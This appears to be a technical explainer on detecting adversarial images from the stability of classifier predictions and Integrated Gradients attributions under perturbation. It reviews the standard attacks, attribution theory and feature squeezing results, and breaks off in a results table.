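# Detecting adversarial inputs from the stability of predictions and explanations under perturbation

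## Adversarial inputs, feature attributions and what a stability test measures

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual example, a faint pattern added to a photograph makes an image classifier mislabel it, though the picture looks the same to a person. A detector is a program that runs alongside the classifier and flags adversarial inputs. Many detectors rely on stability. They add a small disturbance, called the probe, to each incoming input, run the classifier again and measure how much the result changes. Some track the prediction, others track an explanation of the prediction, and a few track both. The explanation is normally an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each pixel or word contributed to the output.

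Tracking the stability of both predictions and explanations takes more computation than tracking one. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the two signals flag mostly different adversarial inputs when both have the same false alarm rate. Whether they do may well depend on how the attacker made the inputs.

### Classifiers and small changes

An image classifier takes in pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes one score for every class. These scores are the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them as $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

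$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. This conversion discards information. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and differences between large gaps barely show in them. With two classes, a gap of 20 logits and a gap of 10 both give the leading class more than 99.99%. A probe that cuts the gap from 20 to 10 therefore changes the logits a lot but the probabilities very little, and a detector that uses only probabilities would miss the change.

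Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial inputs in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as $c$. An altered image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a label other than $c$, its distance $d(x,z)$ from $x$ is at most a limit $\epsilon$, and it is still a valid image.

The choice of distance determines which changes to an image are allowed. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so limits are written as fractions such as 8/255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 levels.

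A limit of 8/255 is far stricter under the L2 norm than under L-infinity, so a detection rate "at 8/255" means little unless the norm is given. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 8/255 allows a distance of only about 0.03 for the whole image. In *PASA*, a paper on a detector that tracks the stability of both predictions and explanations, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) ran one attack on CIFAR-10 under each limit. They measured an average distortion of 1.456 in the L-infinity case and 0.031 in the L2 case.

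Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the model's score is $w^\top x$ and the attacker moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 9.6, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time and the contributions mostly cancel.

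*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption that a network is linear around an input. The network was markedly more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one, which is evidence against the assumption. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

### What the main image attacks produce

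The attacks below require the attacker to be able to compute gradients through the classifier, which measure how fast its output or training loss changes with each pixel value. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class counts as success.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

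$$x^* = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss and $y$ the correct label. Nearly every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$, even when a smaller change would fool the network. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change. Even so, in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to fool one network on 89.4% of inputs from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

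The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and clips the result to stay within $\epsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but it commonly starts from a random point inside the allowed region. Both keep pushing the loss up for as long as they run, even after the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. With a large $\epsilon$, the final input is therefore typically well inside the wrong class.

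PGD needs a hand-chosen step size, and a bad choice makes the attack fail and the defence look good. Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

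The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) solves a different problem. Instead of doing as much damage as possible within a limit, it looks for the smallest change that works. In its L2 version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $t$ the class the attacker is after, and $\lambda$ a weight that the attack tunes by search. The second term falls until the logit of $t$ leads every other logit by $\kappa$, and after that it is flat, so only the size of the change is left to reduce. At the common default of $\kappa = 0$ the result generally lies close to the decision boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds the consequence that matters most for a stability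 test: a further slight perturbation may undo the misclassification. A larger $\kappa$ raises the model's confidence in the wrong class, and *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) uses the name "high-confidence adversarial examples" for the results.

With two classes, a lead of 0.1 logits gives the wrong class a probability of about 52%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%. A probe that shifts the lead by half a logit can flip the first label but not the second. Confidence depends on an attack's settings as well as its type. CW with a high $\kappa$ yields high-confidence inputs, while PGD with a tiny $\epsilon$ may yield inputs that barely cross the boundary. A report of success "against CW" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\kappa$.

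All of these attacks make small changes to pixel values, whereas attacks on text have to swap or misspell words. The pixel attacks, in the form just described, target only the classifier. A detector-aware attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to mislead both it and the classifier, adds terms to the objective.

### Attributions and completeness

An attribution explains one number, usually the logit or probability of one class, by giving every input feature a score. The method that takes the least compute is the plain gradient, which scores each feature by how fast the output changes as that feature changes. This can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At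 $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also reports that raw gradients are unstable in practice under small changes to the input. If attributions vary widely on benign inputs (those that nobody has altered to mislead the model), a detector can't easily use them as a baseline.

Leave-one-out scores a feature by replacing it with a neutral value and measuring how far the output drops. It handles interactions between features poorly. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to twice the original output.

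SHAP avoids the double counting by using the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when added. For $x_1 x_2$, each feature gets one half. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20, so practical versions for large models use a sample of feature subsets. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same input can give somewhat different attributions even before any probe is applied.

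Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $u$ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. On the function that goes flat, the line from 0 to 2 spends half its length on the slope, so IG gives the feature $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the correct total. This holds in general and has the name completeness:

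$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(u)$$

By the chain rule, the integrands sum to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, so their integrals sum to the total change in $F$.

For example, let $F$ be the linear function $F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, with baseline $u = (0,0)$ and input $x = (2,1)$. The gradient is $(3,-2)$ everywhere, so IG gives $6$ to the first feature and $-2$ to the second. These attributions sum to $4$, which equals $F(x) - F(u) = 5 - 1$.

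Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives one half to each feature from the baseline $(0,0)$. From the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives everything to the second feature, because only that feature changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey use this case to argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline. A detector that compares two attributions therefore needs to use the same baseline for both.

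### The stability test

A stability test takes the incoming input $x$, applies the probe to get $x'$, and computes the change. Probes include random noise, masks over some of the features, and image filters. For a detector that uses noise and IG, Bhusal and colleagues define the two changes as

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute values. The first is the prediction sensitivity and the second the attribution sensitivity. The designer measures them on a few thousand benign inputs, picks a threshold that few of these cross, and flags later inputs that cross it.

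The linear function above shows that an attribution can change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose the probe adds 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.3 to $x_2$. The output stays at exactly 5 because the two effects cancel, while the attribution goes from $(6,-2)$ to $(6.6,-2.6)$, a total movement of 1.2. If the probe instead adds 0.2 to $x_1$ and subtracts 0.3 from $x_2$, the attribution and the output both move by 1.2. The example does not establish whether changes that appear only in the attribution have anything to do with an attack. The result also depends on the attribution method. The plain gradient of this function is $(3,-2)$ at every point, so under that method attribution sensitivity would always be zero.

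Detectors use attributions in three ways that are easily confused. Some look for an attribution anomaly, an unusual pattern in the attributions for the input as received, without probing it. ML-LOO, for example, uses the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the attribution scores. Others measure attribution sensitivity, as in $\delta_2$. A third group uses attributions only to choose which features to perturb, and the signal is the resulting change in the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar, older test of attribution methods, which scrambles the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the class score drops. They caution that the class score may drop simply because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. Success with one of these three uses is weak evidence for the others.

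Detectors also differ in the data they need beforehand. A supervised detector learns from both benign and adversarial inputs, so it needs examples of the attacks it will face. An unsupervised detector sets its threshold from benign inputs alone, but it is no longer fully unsupervised if its designers test several probe strengths on adversarial inputs and keep the one that detects best.

### Scoring a detector

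The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Either rate alone is easy to make perfect, so experimenters commonly fix the FPR at 1%, 5% or 10% and report the TPR there. A low FPR matters because attacks are rare in most settings. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, an FPR of 5% means 4,995 false alarms for at most 100 detected attacks.

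The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing. A score with an AUC well below 0.5 can still separate the two groups, because adversarial inputs tend to score lower than benign ones. For example, if five benign inputs score 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and two adversarial inputs score 2 and 4, the adversarial input scores higher in only one of the ten possible pairs (4 against 3), so the AUC is 0.1. A detector that flags high scores and allows one false alarm among the five benign inputs flags only the 8 and catches neither adversarial input. A detector that flags scores below 5 catches both, also with one false alarm. Reversing the score raises the AUC to 0.9.

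The score therefore carries information, but the designer has to know whether to flag large or small movements, and benign inputs alone can't show which. The right direction can also differ between attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced a detector that applies simple image filters to an input and flags it if the prediction moves a lot. When Bhusal and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84 against FGSM and between 0.13 and 0.25 against PGD. For PGD at 32/255 the AUC was 0.13, and the detector caught 0.2% of adversarial inputs at 1% FPR and 0.3% at 10%. Reversing the rule would raise that 0.13 to 0.87 but lower the FGSM results to about 0.2. A two-sided rule, which flags both unusually small and unusually large movements, could catch some inputs from both attacks, but it would have to split its allowance of false alarms between the two ends.

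## What theory predicts about the two signals

Under the filters of *Feature Squeezing*, adversarial inputs moved more than benign ones when they came from FGSM and less when they came from PGD. A simple model of a noise probe shows how one detector can meet both cases. Take a two-class classifier that is linear around the incoming input, and let the margin $m$ be the predicted class's lead in logits. Let $g$ be the L2 norm of the margin's gradient, which is the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the pixels change. The probe adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. The margin then changes by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation $sg$, and the label flips if this change wipes out the lead:

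$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s\,g}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $g = 5$ and $s = 0.1$, the formula gives these values:

| Margin | Chance that the label flips | Average change in the margin | Typical change in the leading class's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 logits | 42% | 0.4 logits | 10 percentage points |
| 1 logit | 2.3% | 0.4 logits | 8 percentage points |
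| 10 logits | practically 0% | 0.4 logits | 0.002 percentage points |

An adversarial input can be less stable or more stable than a benign one, depending on how far past the decision boundary it lies. Suppose a benign CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 1, so that noise flips its label 2.3% of the time. An attack that stops just past the boundary might give the wrong class a lead of 0.1, and noise then flips the label 42% of the time. An attack that uses its whole L-infinity limit of 8/255 can move the margin by about 8.7 if all 3,072 pixel values contribute equally to the gradient. The wrong class then leads by 7.7, and noise almost never flips the label.

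The noise in this example changes the image more than the attack does, with an L2 norm of about 5.5 compared with 1.74, but the noise's effects on the margin mostly cancel out.

Real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found them less linear along attack directions than along random ones, so the flip rates are probably more reliable than the figure of 8.7. With more than two classes, the flip chance is at most the sum of the formula's values over the rival classes.

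The table also shows that the flip rate and the change in probability depend on the margin, but the change in the logits does not. In a linear model, noise moves the logits just as much at a margin of 10 as at a margin of 0.1. The prediction sensitivity $\delta_1$ that Bhusal and colleagues use is a change in logits, so distance from the boundary alone can't affect it. $\delta_1$ can separate adversarial inputs from benign ones only if the network is steeper, flatter or more curved around the adversarial inputs.

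### Adversarial inputs off the data manifold

One explanation for such a difference relies on the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space where real images lie. This region is a tiny part of the space because most combinations of pixel values look like static.

Bhusal and colleagues argue that noise affects simple and complex images differently. On MNIST, they think benign and adversarial images both lie close to the same low-dimensional manifold. Noise barely affects the benign images, but it pushes the adversarial ones off the manifold and changes their logits a lot. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), they think benign images lie near decision boundaries, where noise can move them into regions unfamiliar to the model. Adversarial images, in their view, are already in such regions, so further noise has little effect on them.

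This account fits the opposite patterns they measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As separate evidence, they plotted 10,000 benign images and their FGSM versions at 8/255 in two dimensions. The two groups overlap for MNIST and mostly separate for CIFAR-10. The plot is weak evidence. They made it with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. They also plotted the activations of the network's second-to-last layer instead of the pixels. A successful attack has to change those activations, since the logits depend on them, so a separation there doesn't show that the images themselves left the data manifold.

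Even if adversarial inputs lie off the manifold, it isn't clear that they should respond less to noise. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) includes a theorem that a function on a manifold can be extended to the space around it with any derivatives perpendicular to the manifold. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every real image and have completely different slopes just off the manifold. Trained networks aren't arbitrary functions, and training may well favour flat regions there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Being off the manifold is a reason to expect unusual sensitivity, either high or low.

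### The single-layer derivation

Bhusal and colleagues also link the two signals with a theoretical argument. They start with a single-layer network $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a smooth function $H$. For this network, IG has an exact formula, which *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already stated.

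The derivation is short. At any point $v$ on the path from the baseline $u$ to the input $x$, the derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i H'(w \cdot v)$. The weight $w_i$ is the same along the whole path, so it comes out of the integral. What is left is the average slope of $H$ along the path, which equals the total rise in $F$ divided by the total rise in the weighted sum. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big]\,\frac{w_i (x_i - u_i)}{w \cdot (x-u)}$$

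Each feature gets a share of the output change equal to its share of the change in the weighted sum.

Bhusal and colleagues then apply noise $\Delta = x' - x$. They approximate the difference between the two attributions by a single IG attribution that runs from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\delta_2 \approx \|\mathrm{IG}(x' \text{ from baseline } x)\|_1 = |F(x') - F(x)| \cdot \frac{\sum_i |w_i \Delta_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i \Delta_i\right|}$$

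They treat $w$ as constant and conclude that attribution sensitivity is proportional to the change in the prediction. They take this as a reason to use attribution sensitivity in a detector. But if the proportionality were exact, attribution sensitivity would add nothing to the prediction signal, because both scores would rank all inputs in the same order and flag the same ones at any given FPR. Measuring both can help only to the extent that the proportionality fails.

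The approximation fails first in the step from two attributions to one. That step is exact if $H$ is linear. If $H$ is nonlinear, the attributions still have the right sum, but the split between features can be wrong. For example, let $H$ rise linearly from 0 to 1 and then stay flat, with weights $(1,1)$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Adding 0.2 to the first feature leaves the output at 1, so the approximation gives no change in attribution. The exact formula gives about 0.545 and 0.455, a total movement of 0.09. Smoothing the corner in $H$ hardly changes these numbers. The same error can occur when a detector explains a probability that is already close to 1.

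The fraction on the right of the approximation is a bigger problem, because it contains the noise $\Delta$ and so varies with every draw even when $w$ is constant. It is never below 1, and it has no upper limit because the positive and negative terms in the denominator can cancel almost completely. With 3,072 equal weights and Gaussian noise, its median is about 66, with one draw in ten below 27 and one in ten above 350.

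In a linear model with equal weights, the change in the output varies much more from one noise draw to the next than the change in the attribution does. The output change is a sum of 3,072 terms that mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of its absolute value is about 76% of the mean. The attribution change adds up the absolute values of the same terms, so nothing cancels, and its standard deviation is only about 1.4% of the mean. Attribution sensitivity could therefore measure how steep the model is more precisely, at least when the detector uses only one noisy copy of each input.

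In the linear case, the proportionality does hold when averaged over many draws. The mean output change is about $0.8\,s\,\|w\|_2$ and the mean attribution change is about $0.8\,s\,\|w\|_1$. The ratio of the second to the first is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which ranges from 1, if a single input value has all the weight, to about 55, if all 3,072 values have equal weight. A single-layer network has fixed weights, so this ratio is the same for every input.

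A deep network's gradients, unlike a linear model's, differ from input to input, and so does the number of pixels over which they spread. Attribution sensitivity could therefore contain information that prediction sensitivity lacks. Bhusal and colleagues show ImageNet heat maps in which positive attributions spread over more pixels in adversarial images than in benign ones. A few heat maps can't establish that this pattern is general, but if it is, adversarial inputs should have high attribution sensitivity relative to their prediction sensitivity.

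### What completeness guarantees

A weaker relationship between the signals holds for networks of any depth. Keep the baseline $u$ and the explained class fixed. By completeness, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(u)$ before the probe and to $F(x') - F(u)$ after it. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline term:

$$\sum_i \big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x') - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big] = F(x') - F(x)$$

A sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum, so

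$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 \ge |F(x') - F(x)|$$

The L1 change in the attribution is at least as large as the change in the explained class's output. This is an inference from the definition of completeness, not a published finding. It holds even when the network is nonlinear or the probe is large. It also applies to all path methods, not just IG. These methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) includes completeness among the axioms that characterise them.

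The converse is false, because the change in the output puts no upper limit on the change in the attribution. In the earlier linear example, $F = 2a - 2b$, adding 0.1 to both features leaves the output unchanged and moves the attribution by 0.4. If both coefficients were a thousand times larger, the output would still not change, but the attribution would move by 400.

Attribution sensitivity can miss inputs that prediction sensitivity catches, even though the attribution must change by at least as much as the explained logit, because each signal has its own threshold. Suppose benign inputs rarely move the logit by more than 2 or the attribution by more than 60. An input that moves the logit by 5 crosses the prediction threshold, but the bound only guarantees an attribution change of at least 5, far below 60. The bound is similarly loose for a detector that flags unusually small movements.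 If the attribution changes by 0.5, the logit moved by at most 0.5, but a logit that hardly moves may come with a large attribution change.

The bound can also fail entirely. Many attribution tools explain whichever class the model currently predicts, so a label flip changes the function $F$ between the two measurements. Suppose classes A and B have logits of 5 and 4, noise swaps the two values, and both logits are 0 at the baseline. The attributions sum to 5 before and after the flip, so they can satisfy completeness without changing at all. A detector can avoid this by explaining the original class both times.

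Bhusal and colleagues' $\delta_1$ adds up the changes in all the logits, whereas IG explains only one, so a large $\delta_1$ does not guarantee a large attribution change. In a ten-class model, the explained logit might stay the same while the other nine each move by 1. Then $\delta_1$ is 9, but the bound guarantees only that the attribution change is at least 0. Computing IG separately for every class and adding up the changes would restore the guarantee, but with ten classes it would take about ten times as many gradient calculations.

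Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1. If a detector explains probabilities, the bound applies only to changes in probability, not in the logits.

Some ways of processing attributions also remove or weaken the guarantee. If a detector takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1, the total is the same for every input and contains no information about the output. If it measures the attribution change with the L2 norm, the guaranteed minimum for 3,072 features is about 55 times smaller.

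*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* points out that the usual approximation of IG need not satisfy completeness. Any difference between the errors in the two sums must then be subtracted from the bound. The paper also reports that replacing the usual left-hand sum with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each step, can make the approximation much more accurate.

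### Attributions that move while the prediction stays

Real image classifiers behave similarly to the artificial example $F = 2a - 2b$. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that alter its attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested three attribution methods on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images: plain gradients, IG, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The attributions changed greatly, while the model's confidence hardly changed. IG was the most resistant of the three methods.

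Their control condition is more relevant to a detector because it resembles an ordinary probe on benign inputs. They shifted every pixel value up or down at random by 8 levels out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The overall shape of the attribution maps changed much less. A detector that compares exact pixel rankings would therefore find large changes on benign images, and it could flag an adversarial input only if that input's attribution changed even more.

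Ghorbani and colleagues also analysed when the prediction and the explanation are vulnerable to the same perturbations. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $\nabla^2 F\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 F$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a single-layer network, the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes both the gradient and the prediction most. They prove that this isn't true in a simple two-layer network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the most damaging directions for the explanation and for the prediction, and they conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. Bhusal and colleagues' derivation therefore relies on an unusual case, the single-layer network, in which the same perturbation does most harm to both. The angle measurements cover only plain gradients and worst-case directions, so they don't show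 how closely the two signals agree under random noise.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new attribution should look like. They minimised

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x_{\text{adv}}) - F(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution, $h^t$ the target attribution, taken from a different image, and $\gamma$ a weight that controls how strictly the output has to stay the same. They tested six attribution methods, including IG, on 100 ImageNet images each. The altered images closely reproduced the target attributions, no label changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001.

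Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically why similar images with the same output can have very different gradients. All the inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but if the surface is curved, the gradient turns. On a circle of radius 0.1, a move of 0.1 along the edge turns the gradient by about 57 degrees. For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the maximum curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Two similar images can be far apart along the surface, so their gradients may be very different.

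These experiments used image classifiers of the 2010s, but newer models have the same weakness. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, attacked IG on six models, three of them vision transformers, without changing the predicted label. They divided the percentage change in the attribution by the percentage change in the input. The median worst-case ratio ranged from 41 to 117 across the six models.

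Attribution sensitivity therefore carries information that prediction sensitivity doesn't. But these experiments don't show that it is a good detection signal, because the altered images keep their original labels and so aren't adversarial inputs in the sense used here. Attribution sensitivity would be useful if ordinary attacks tended to leave images where the output surface is unusually curved or flat. The geometric argument allows for both possibilities but doesn't establish how common either is.

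### What stable attribution methods would do to the signal

Researchers who want trustworthy explanations regard this instability as a defect and try to remove it. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, with the smooth function softplus. Their upper bound on the gradient's change is proportional to $\beta$, a parameter that controls how sharply softplus bends, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the explanation provably more stable. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages attributions over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect but takes more computation.

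A more stable attribution method improves detection only if it reduces attribution changes on benign inputs by a larger factor than those on adversarial inputs. If it reduced every change to a thousandth of its size, the threshold would shrink by the same factor and the detector would flag the same inputs.

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method that Myana and colleagues propose, shows what else can happen. Like IG, it moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and divides the output change at each step among the features. IG divides it roughly in proportion to the gradients. ERIG gives feature $i$ the share

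$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that feature and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The shares are positive and sum to 1 at every step. ERIG therefore satisfies completeness, and the bound above applies to it.

Myana and colleagues split the change in an ERIG attribution into a part that comes from the change in the model's output along the path and a part that comes from changes in the shares. The upper limit on the second part falls in proportion to $1/\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, all the shares approach the same value, and in the limit every feature gets an equal part of the output change. The L1 change in the attribution is then exactly $|F(x') - F(x)|$, the smallest value that completeness allows. Attribution sensitivity therefore equals the prediction sensitivity of the explained class, so it adds no information.

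For a linear function this happens at every temperature, because the gradients and shares are the same everywhere. In the example $F = 2a - 2b$, the gradients are 2 and -2, so both features always get half. Adding 0.1 to each moves the IG attribution by 0.4 and the ERIG attribution by 0. Any ERIG movement beyond the minimum must therefore come from the network's non-linearity. ERIG would probably erase much of the signal if adversarial inputs stand out because gradients spread over more pixels. At a moderate temperature, it could isolate the signal if they stand out because the network is more curved around them. Both predictions are deductions from the formula. Myana and colleagues tested how faithful, well localised, stable and noisy the attributions are, but not whether they help detect adversarial inputs.

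Myana and colleagues did find that ERIG was far more stable than IG at their recommended temperature of $\tau = 3$. They applied 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest change in the attribution. Measured as an absolute L2 distance, the changes were about 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG, depending on the model. Much of that difference arises because ERIG attributions are much smaller numbers. When they compared percentage changes in the attribution with percentage changes in the input, ERIG was 4 to 84 times more stable. The relative figure is more informative for a detector, because a threshold adjusts to the scale.

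Changing the classifier can also stabilize attributions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training, in which the model learns from both adversarial and ordinary inputs, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. This would alter both signals. A network with smaller gradients flips fewer labels under noise at the same margin. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* also shows for simple models that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of weak features, which concentrates the weight on fewer pixels. If only 100 of 3,072 pixel values had weight, all equal, the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ would fall from about 55 to 10. Attribution sensitivity would then be closer to the minimum set by the prediction, so the signals may overlap more in adversarially trained models than in ordinary ones.

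*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean agreement between repeated runs on the same unchanged input. Runs can differ when the explanation method has a random component, as SHAP and LIME do. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. Conti et al. ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. SHAP's feature rankings were generally more reproducible than LIME's, and on two of the datasets its scores were nearly identical in every run. A detector that uses such a method could reduce this variation by averaging several runs or by reusing the same random samples for $x$ and $x'$.

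## Experiments that measure only changes in the prediction

The simplest stability detectors compute no attributions, so their detection rates show how many adversarial inputs remain for a second signal to catch. The first three designs described here date from 2017 and 2019 and were tested on convolutional image classifiers from those years.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing*, by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, bases its detector on the idea that an image contains far more detail than a classifier needs. Its probes, called squeezers, remove some of that detail. One reduces colour depth. To store a pixel value between 0 and 1 in $i$ bits, it multiplies the value by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so an attack that raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the squeezed image. Another squeezer is a median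 filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window and so removes isolated extreme values. A third, non-local means, averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

The detector runs the classifier on the original image $x$ and on each squeezed copy $x_k$, and compares the probabilities $p$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \|p(x) - p(x_k)\|_1$$

The score lies between 0 and 2 and equals twice the total probability that moves between classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. For CIFAR-10 this was 1.14, so the detector flags an image only if squeezing moves more than 57 percentage points of probability. For MNIST it was 0.0029, or about 0.15 percentage points, because the one-bit filter hardly affects the network's output on benign digits.

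They took the maximum over several squeezers because different squeezers work against different attacks. On MNIST, the one-bit filter caught every image from the L2 version of CW but only 56% of those from the L0 version, which makes large changes to a few pixels. A median filter with a 3×3 window caught 89% to 100% of the L0 images. The best combination, the one-bit filter with a 2×2 median filter, caught 98.2% of all adversarial images, compared with 90.3% for the best single squeezer. On CIFAR-10, the best combination gained less than one percentage point over the 2×2 median filter alone. A second probe can therefore help detect images that the first one misses, without any attributions, but it doesn't always.

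For each dataset, Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images with nine to eleven attacks. They used half of the resulting images to set up the detector and half to test it. The best combinations caught 98.2% on MNIST at an FPR of 4.0%, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 at 4.9%, and 85.9% on ImageNet at 8.3%. Stricter thresholds lowered detection to 62% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1.3% and to 79% on MNIST at 0.4%.

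The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Targeted? | Average confidence | Average L2 change | Detected |
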